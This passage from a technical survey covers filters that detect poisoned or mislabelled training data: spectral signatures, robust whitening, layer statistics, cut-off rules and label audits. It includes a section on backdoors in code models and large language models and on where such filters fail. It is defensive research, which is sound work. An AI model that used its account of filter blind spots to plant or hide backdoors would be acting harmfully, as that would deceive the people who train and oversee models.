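When bad examples form a separate group, they add variance along the line between that group and the good examples. Mahalanobis distance divides by this variance, whereas the spectral score uses it to find the bad group. Unlike FINE, the spectral score subtracts the mean first, so high scores mark the suspicious examples.

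Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the means of the clean and poisoned embeddings are far enough apart:

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poisoned}} \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma$ is the largest standard deviation of either group in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is now the actual poisoned share. Some cut-off then misses less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned examples and flags less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean ones. With 5% poisoned examples, the means must be about 11 standard deviations apart, and with 1% about 24. The method can work with smaller gaps, but this proof doesn't cover them.

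They tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000. Before filtering, the backdoors worked on 74–99.9% of test images with the trigger. In 14 of 16 reported settings, the filter left at most ten poisoned images, and in the worst case it left 57 of 250. After retraining, the backdoors' success rate was within one percentage point of the rate at which a network trained on clean data misclassifies the same images. Ordinary accuracy stayed at 92–93%. The filter also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one varied class, "pets".

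The same scores computed from raw pixels failed, so the network has to learn the trigger before the method can detect it. Tran and colleagues reported results for the layer where the filter removed the most poisoned images on average, but a real defender wouldn't know which layer that was.

### Robust covariance makes weak signatures visible

The spectral score fails if the clean examples vary more in some other direction. Suppose the clean examples in a class have a standard deviation of 5 along their widest direction and 1 along the direction in which the poisoned examples differ. If 5% of the class is poisoned, the poisoned examples must be, on average, more than 22 units from the clean average before that direction becomes the widest.

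Hayase and colleagues solve this by whitening the data, which means rescaling it so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. Before whitening, they reduce the embeddings to fewer dimensions and robustly estimate the clean mean and covariance. They then score each example with a compromise between the spectral score, which uses only the widest direction, and the squared Mahalanobis distance, which treats all directions alike. In one test with 250 poisoned images, scoring by the widest direction alone missed 97, Mahalanobis distance missed 69, and the compromise missed 30.

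These are the backdoor success rates on CIFAR-10 for two kinds of trigger, after filtering and retraining:

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No filter | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| First kind | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| First kind | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Second kind | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |
| Second kind | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 0.0% |

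Plain spectral signatures did much worse here than in the original tests, probably because the triggers were different. With 125 images of the first kind, filtering even strengthened the backdoor, because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones.

The robust estimate was essential in many of these tests. Of 125 poisoned images of the second kind, whitening with the ordinary covariance removed 67, while whitening with the robust estimate removed 124. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proves that without robust whitening, filtering can fail to reduce the share of poisoned data at all.

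The number of dimensions also mattered. Keeping 20 dimensions removed 77% of the poisoned images on average but none in the worst case. Hayase and colleagues instead chose the number that made the remaining signature strongest, which raised the average to 98% and the worst case to 87%.

### Layer statistics and class centroids

*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) presents a defence against attacks that target chosen inputs and use training data whose labels all look correct. It addresses transfer learning, where a pretrained network supplies the embeddings and the user trains only a small classifier on top.

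They argue that the last layer is not always enough to expose such images, so they use statistics from many layers. At each batch-normalisation layer, which rescales the network's internal signals, they record the mean and variance of every channel. Averaging over a class gives it a centroid. The distance from an image $x$ to class $c$ is

$$d(x,c) = \sum_{l} \gamma_l \Big[\beta\, d_{\cos}\big(m_l(x), m_l(c)\big) + (1-\beta)\, d_{\cos}\big(v_l(x), v_l(c)\big)\Big]$$

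where $m_l$ and $v_l$ are the means and variances at layer $l$, $d_{\cos}$ is the cosine distance, and $\gamma_l$ and $\beta$ are chosen weights. They remove an image if the nearest centroid belongs to a class other than its label. This is the negative-margin rule, applied to layer statistics instead of a single embedding.

The main test used 50 CIFAR-10 images per class to train the small classifier, with poisoned images amounting to 14% of the data. The attacks aimed to make 30 images of frogs pass as ships, and the results include only attacks that succeeded when there was no filter. These are average success rates over four networks:

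| Published attack | Neighbour vote | Spectral signatures | Layer statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 8.4% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 66.1% | 55.4% | 4.2% |
| Gradient Matching | 47.7% | 66.0% | 4.0% |

Accuracy on ordinary test images was 89.6% with clean data and remained at that level when the layer statistics were used. With spectral signatures, it fell to 65–67% against the two stronger attacks. EPIC, which removes examples with isolated gradients, stopped every attack on one of the networks, but reduced that network's accuracy from 89.5% to 74% at best. When De Gaspari and colleagues pretrained the network on a different dataset, the layer statistics still kept attack success rates below 5%.

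These are the best results for a centroid score against this kind of attack, but they come from one pair of classes. All three attacks are also older than the defence, so they weren't designed to evade it. The method needs a suitable pretrained network, so it doesn't yet work for training from scratch.

### When poisoned and clean examples overlap

All these filters depend on poisoned and clean examples being separated in the vectors they use. If both kinds of example have the same distribution, every score computed from those vectors has an AUROC of 0.5, even with robust estimates.

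This failure has occurred in practice. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and limited the filter's search to the poisoned class. The filter flagged 135 images per class. Picking that many at random would have caught about 17 poisoned images, but for most pairs of classes the filter caught none. The paper attributes this to the lack of separation between poisoned and clean embeddings. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which studies small synthetic training sets condensed from larger ones, found that SPECTRE's detection was inconsistent across datasets and calls it unreliable against the paper's strongest attack.

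One option is to use an encoder that was never trained on the suspect data. If a poisoned truck is labelled "deer", this encoder should still place it among the trucks, so its prototype margin would look like that of any other mislabelled image. But the encoder may barely respond to the trigger, and spectral signatures depend on a network having learned it. A poisoned image with the correct label could therefore go unnoticed.

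Combining two scores can cover both cases. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP as the outside encoder and flags an example if either of two scores is suspicious. The combined filter catches at least as many poisoned examples as either score alone. Its false alarm rate is at most the sum of theirs, so if each score flags 5% of clean examples, the combination flags at most 10%. The paper gives a finite-sample version of this guarantee, but it takes each score's miss rate as given, and an attacker who evaded both scores would violate that assumption.

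Another option is to look at local density instead of class means. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) does this for pairs of images and captions, which have no classes to average.

### Code and language-model training data

On code, how well spectral signatures work can depend heavily on the settings. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested 28 versions of the method against nine attacks on models that summarise code. The attacks used three kinds of trigger and poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. In five of the nine cases, at least one other version left a lower attack success rate than the usual settings did. The largest improvement was from 100% to 4%. In another case, even the best version left a success rate of 99%.

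A defender couldn't simply have picked those versions, because Le and colleagues identified them by retraining the model and running the attack. The number of directions of variation did matter at 1% poisoning, where the attack's average success rate was 11% with at least ten directions and 98% with three or fewer. It made little difference at higher poisoning rates.

They also found that recall was a poor guide to protection, with a rank correlation of 0.31 overall and about zero at 5% and 10% poisoning. The share of the remaining data that was clean was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.76. Someone who compares filters only by how many poisoned examples they catch may therefore choose the wrong one.

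For language models, poisoned examples can be unusually close together instead of unusually far out. Many backdoors make the model produce the same text, so the poisoned answers resemble one another. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this similarity in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*. They first pick out answers that differ greatly from those of a small reference model, then turn these into vectors of weighted word counts and cluster them. They keep only the cluster whose members lie furthest from their centre on average, whereas a rule that removes distant examples would favour keeping the tighter clusters.

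On two translation datasets, this method caught 96–99.8% of the poisoned examples with a false alarm rate of 0.0%. Filtering cut the backdoors' success rate in a fine-tuned Llama 2 model from 80–92% to 0%. But the method needs answers that share a pattern and a reference model that the same attacker hasn't poisoned. It would probably discard some good answers from a clean dataset, because it treats every cluster but one as poisoned.

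Poisoned examples are much harder to detect when they share no pattern. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples, meant to make a model leak private training data, with 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples. It ran three anomaly detectors on the instructions, the answers, and both together. Most combinations of detector and text found no poisoned examples, and the best had an F1 score of only 0.378. The poisoned examples read like normal, relevant training data. None of the three detectors is a prototype score, but a prototype score would face the same difficulty.

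*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) found that recent models such as Qwen3 still learn backdoors from poisoned fine-tuning data. Some newer defences don't compare examples with one another. *GradSentry* (2026), for instance, assesses each example by the structure of its own gradient.

Other methods examine the finished model. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) looks for shifts in a model's internal vectors and reports an AUROC of 1.000 for recognising models fine-tuned on data that was 1% contaminated. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) needs only the model's outputs before and after fine-tuning. It finds the tasks on which the model's predictions changed most, then searches the model's answers for new content that keeps recurring. In tests on 216 models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10 to 50 poisoned ones, detection closely tracked how well the attack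 worked, and the method raised few false alarms on clean models. By design, it reports only content that appears in at least 60% of the answers to a task, so it misses weaker attacks.

The two audits don't identify the poisoned examples, so they can't replace a filter. They can show that poisoned data got past a filter, which ordinary test accuracy usually can't.

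## How can the cut-off be set and the score checked on a new dataset?

A prototype score only ranks examples, so someone has to choose a cut-off for which ones to act on. A poor cut-off can give poor results even when the ranking is good. Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023) tried different cut-offs for the gradient score TracIn in *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*. TracIn's F1 score dropped substantially when the cut-off was too high or too low.

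### Common cut-off rules

In this table, $s_i$ is any score that is higher for more suspicious examples, such as own-class distance, and $m(i)$ is the prototype margin.

| Rule | Flag example $i$ when | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square quantile | $d_M(i)^2 > F_D^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ | The class is Gaussian, with a known mean and covariance |
| Median absolute deviation (MAD) | $s_i > \text{median} + k \cdot \text{MAD}$ | Most examples are good, and their scores follow a bell curve |
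| Two-part mixture | $\phi_2\,\mathcal N(s_i;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2) > \phi_1\,\mathcal N(s_i;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)$ | Good and bad scores form two bell curves |
| Fixed budget | $s_i$ is in the top share $b$ of scores | About a share $b$ of the examples are bad |
| Sign of the margin | $m(i) < 0$ | Good examples lie nearest their own prototype |

**Chi-square quantile.** If a class is Gaussian in $D$ dimensions, its squared Mahalanobis distances follow a chi-square distribution with cumulative distribution function $F_D$. The user picks the share $\alpha$ of good examples to flag by mistake, and the cut-off is the squared distance at which $F_D$ equals $1-\alpha$. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) used this rule to find defects in images in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*. Keeping only the directions with the most variance gave fewer false alarms but worse detection.

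The rule is fragile when the data has many dimensions. With 768 dimensions and $\alpha = 1\%$, the cut-off is a squared distance of 862. If one class has 10% more variance in every direction than the shared covariance, the rule flags 34% of its good examples instead of 1%. The rule can also flag too few examples. When squared distances in a class of 1,000 images are computed with that class's own covariance, they vary so little around their average of 767 that almost no good example reaches 862.

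Real classes often differ by more than 10%. Based on Müller and Hein's figures, the variance of a class in a typical direction differed from the shared value by about 50% for SwinV2-B, and by about 22% for a vision transformer that fit the Gaussian model better. They also used Q–Q plots, which compare sorted observed values with those a chosen distribution predicts, and found far more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. Anyone who plans to use the chi-square rule should make such a plot first. If the plot shows a poor fit, the ranking may still be useful. In *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data* (2026), distances computed from welding data did not meet the model's assumptions but still separated good and bad examples well.

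The **median absolute deviation** (MAD) uses medians, so a minority of extreme scores has little effect on it. If the scores of good examples follow a bell curve, $k = 4$ puts the cut-off 2.7 standard deviations above the middle and flags 0.35% of those examples. Shah and colleagues chose this rule for crop data because it adapts to the spread of each group. They also capped the share of examples flagged.

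The share of good examples flagged also depends on the shape of the score distribution. For a Gaussian class in two dimensions, $k = 4$ flags 1.2% of good examples if the score is the Mahalanobis distance and 7.3% if it is the squared distance, because squaring stretches the upper tail.

The **two-part mixture** rule fits two bell curves to the scores, with weights $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ for the shares of good and bad examples. In RoLT, Wei and colleagues compare the curves without the weights, which treats good and bad examples as equally common. Suppose 5% of examples are bad and score three standard deviations higher on average than good ones, with the same spread. Without the weights, the rule catches 93% of the bad examples, but only 42% of the examples it flags are bad. With the weights, it catches 70% of the bad examples, and 85% of the examples it flags are bad.

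A better fit with two curves doesn't prove that a class contains errors, because a single skewed group of good scores can produce it too.

A **fixed budget** flags the same percentage of examples however clean the data are. Flagging the top 5% of 10,000 correctly labelled examples gives 500 false alarms. If 1% of the labels are wrong, at least 80% of the flags are mistaken. If 20% are wrong, the same budget misses at least 75% of the errors. A budget makes sense when people have time to check only a limited number of examples, but it's a poor rule for automatic removal.

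Using the **sign of the margin** as the cut-off needs no tuning, but it flags good examples wherever classes overlap, and it misses most errors once the model has memorised the labels. Li and colleagues tried this rule after two epochs of training on CIFAR-10H labels, each from one randomly chosen annotator. The margin rule and similar rules flagged 8.9–9.7% of the images, but only 5.2% had wrong labels, so at least four in ten flags were mistaken.

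### How the error rate changes the value of a flag

Let $\pi$ be the share of labels that are wrong, $R$ the share of wrong labels that the score catches, and $F$ the share of correct labels that it flags. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) F}$$

Take a score with $R = 80\%$ and $F = 5\%$, and a dataset of 10,000 examples:

| Wrong labels | Wrong labels caught | Correct labels flagged | Precision |
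|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 14% |
| 5% | 400 of 500 | 475 of 9,500 | 46% |
| 20% | 1,600 of 2,000 | 400 of 8,000 | 80% |

With 1% wrong labels, six in seven flags are mistaken, and $F$ would have to fall to 0.8% before half of them were right.

It is tempting to run the calculation backwards and estimate the error rate from the share of examples flagged, $q$:

$$\pi = \frac{q - F}{R - F}$$

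With 5% wrong labels, the score flags 8.75% of the data, and the formula correctly gives 5%. But if $F$ is 7% on the new dataset and the score flags 8.75%, only 2.4% of labels are wrong, while a user who assumes $F$ is 5% would still calculate 5%. The rates $R$ and $F$ from a published benchmark are therefore not enough, and the user has to check some labels.

### Having people check a sample

The most informative check is to mix a random sample of flagged examples with a random sample of unflagged ones and have people judge them without knowing which are which. The flagged sample gives the precision, and the unflagged sample shows how many errors the score missed.

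Precision is much easier to measure than recall. In the row with 5% wrong labels, checking 100 of the 875 flagged examples would estimate precision to within about 10 percentage points. The 9,125 unflagged examples contain 100 errors, so a sample of 100 would include about one, and a third of such samples would include none. Finding none is consistent with an error rate of up to 3%, or about 270 missed errors, so recall could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. For this reason, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) say in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* that determining true recall on real data is generally infeasible, though sampling can give an estimate.

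Sampling more heavily where errors are likely, such as just below the cut-off, helps if the estimate corrects for the unequal sampling. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes an audit of CIFAR-10N that divides the 50,000 images into 40 groups by their label and whether two other annotators agree with it. The method updates its predicted error rates as labels are checked. It reports the overall rate with a confidence sequence, an interval that stays valid however often one looks at it, so checking can stop once the estimate is precise enough. Bands of prototype distance could serve as groups in the same way.

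The result also depends on the reviewers. Chong and colleagues paid workers to recheck labels that confident learning had flagged, because the workers in an earlier study had often disagreed and some had spent too little time reading. They added safeguards against careless and fraudulent answers. The share of flags counted as errors fell from 55% to 41% on film reviews and from 73% to 51% on product reviews. The flagged examples were the same in both studies, so the difference came entirely from the reviewing.

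Reviewers can't settle a case if they can't see the necessary evidence. For example, satellite photographs don't show the seasonal changes that distinguish many crops, which limited the audit by Shah and colleagues. That audit also covered only flagged samples, so it could not reveal errors among the rest.

### Injecting known errors

Another check is to change some labels deliberately and see whether the score flags them. This measures both precision and recall with almost no manual labelling. If the network learned from the labels, it has to be retrained on the altered ones, because otherwise it can't have memorised the injected errors. The prototypes also need to be recomputed.

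When a user tests the score by corrupting labels on purpose, errors already in the data distort the result because they are counted as correct labels, as *AQuA* (2023) warns. Suppose 5% of labels are already wrong and the user corrupts another 5%. If the score flags 80% of the wrong labels in each group and 5% of the correct labels, its true precision is 64%, but its measured precision is only 32%.

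The bigger problem is choosing realistic errors. There are several options besides random labels:

- Move labels to a similar class, or to the class that another model ranks second.
- Use the labels of individual annotators who disagreed with the final label. Chong and colleagues either sample such disagreements at random or take all of one annotator's, which imitates a poorly trained worker.
- Simulate annotators with models. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) found that labels made this way were closer to real human labels than random changes were, including random changes that copied which classes people confuse.
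- Label the data with crude automatic rules, as in one part of the benchmark in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024).

### Why random errors are too easy

A randomly assigned wrong label usually puts a typical image in an unrelated class, far from that class's prototype, but people mostly mislabel images that look like the class they wrongly choose. Li and colleagues found that in CIFAR-10H, 62% of wrong labels were on images where fewer than 90% of annotators chose the true class, compared with 10% of correct labels.

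The kind of label error strongly affects how well a distance score works. Suppose the average dog lies five standard deviations from the average cat. If random errors label typical dogs as "cat", the AUROC for distance along the line between the two averages is above 0.999. If people mislabel only cat-like dogs, which lie on average two standard deviations from the average cat, the AUROC falls to about 0.92, assuming the same spread.

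Several studies allow a direct comparison. Pickler and colleagues used the same small network on CIFAR-10 with random and human errors, and checked as many images as there were errors. Li and colleagues' results for the prototype margin come from networks that had memorised their labels. Brackets show the share of labels that were wrong:

| Result | Random errors | Human errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors left, CIFAR-10 (Pickler and colleagues) | 7.2% (20%), 5.7% (50%) | 23.4% (9%), 12.6% (40%) |
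| Margin AUROC, CIFAR-10, convolutional network (Li and colleagues) | 0.956 (20%) | 0.860 (17%) |
| Margin AUROC, CIFAR-100, vision transformer (Li and colleagues) | 0.982 (20%), 0.935 (60%) | 0.869 (40%) |

When around 40% of labels were wrong, Pickler and colleagues' best all-round method left about twice as many human errors as the results for random errors would suggest. The gap between human and random errors is smaller before the model memorises the labels, at least on CIFAR-10. After two epochs, the training loss of Li and colleagues' vision transformer had an AUROC of 0.999 for random errors and 0.993 for human errors at similar error rates.

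Even errors made by people vary in how hard they are to find. Chong and colleagues ranked words in tweets by the loss of a language model trained to identify parts of speech, then checked the highest-loss words, as many as there were errors. When 5% of the labels were errors from individual dissenting workers, this found 65% of the errors. When the errors were labels on which most of the crowd disagreed with experts, about 20% of all labels, it found only 47%. Random checking would have found 5% and 20%, so the advantage over chance fell from 13 times to about 2.4 times. A model can learn a mistake that most people make because the mistake is consistent.

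Testing on injected errors can also favour the wrong method. Srikanth and colleagues designed a detector that applies confident learning to a simple classifier on CLIP embeddings. On CIFAR-100 with 30% asymmetric noise, its F1 score was 0.851, while the next-best method scored 0.753. On human errors, it scored 0.739, the lowest of five methods. The best method scored 0.779 by comparing each image with the class names and ignoring the dataset's labels.

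Random errors also don't reliably show how much real errors will harm the final model. Chong and colleagues found that human errors damaged accuracy more than random ones did, while *NoisywikiHow* (2023) found that models generalised much better with real errors than with random ones at the same rate. An injected test is still worth running because a score that misses random errors is unlikely to find human ones, but success should be treated as an upper limit on how well the score will find real errors.

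### Checking the embedding and who gets flagged

If the embedding doesn't separate the classes, no cut-off will make the margin reliable. A common measure of separation for an example is the silhouette,

$$\frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

where $a_i$ is its average distance to examples with its own label and $b_i$ is its average distance to those of the nearest other class. Values near 1 mean good separation, and values near 0 mean overlap. Shah and colleagues use a similar measure to restore full weight to flagged samples in areas where crops are hard to tell apart, which rarely proved necessary.

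Held-out examples with trusted labels give a better measure of separation than the training data, which memorisation can make look well separated. The share of these held-out examples with negative margins also estimates what fraction of good examples the margin rule will flag.

Comparing two encoders can reveal flags that depend on one network's peculiarities. If each encoder independently flags 5% of 10,000 examples, they will agree on only about 25, so a much larger overlap means that both respond to something in the data, though that could still be a rare subgroup. One encoder's flags can also be better than another's. When Shah and colleagues switched to another encoder, AlphaEarth, the share of the most suspicious maize samples that looked like real anomalies rose from 66% to 96%.

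Counting flags by class and by any known subgroup shows where cleaning will remove the most data. A high count may mean bad labels or only a varied class, so it is a guide to where to look. Differences in counts between classes sometimes reflect real differences in label quality. On CIFAR-100N after two epochs, the share of each class flagged by Li and colleagues' gradient test correlated with the class's true rate of label errors at 0.93 in one network and 0.84 in another.

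### Retraining with a control

To find out whether cleaning helps, the user has to retrain the model with and without the flagged examples, and once more after removing the same number of random examples, as Li and colleagues did. It makes sense to remove as many random examples from each class as were flagged in it, because changing the class balance can itself affect accuracy.

Confirming a small gain in accuracy takes repeated runs. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a difference between two single runs has to exceed about 2.2 points to be convincing. A difference of about 1 point is enough when comparing the averages of two sets of five runs.

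The cut-off should be chosen on one set of examples with trusted labels and tested on another. Srikanth and colleagues did this for chest X-rays, using a validation set labelled by radiologists to choose how much training data to remove for each condition. When they trained on only 5% of the data, cleaning raised the AUROC for detecting an enlarged heart by 3.3 points on separate test data. When they trained on all of it, the gains mostly disappeared, and results for one condition seemed to get worse. They did not compare their method with removing examples at random.

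The test labels need checking too, since they may share the training labels' mistakes. In Chong and colleagues' tweet data, a model that scored 89.3% on the crowd's labels scored only 82.0% on the experts' labels. Chong and colleagues then checked the validation and test labels their detector ranked most suspicious, as many as there were errors, and corrected the wrong ones. Measured accuracy fell only to 88.5%, because most of the crowd's systematic mistakes remained.
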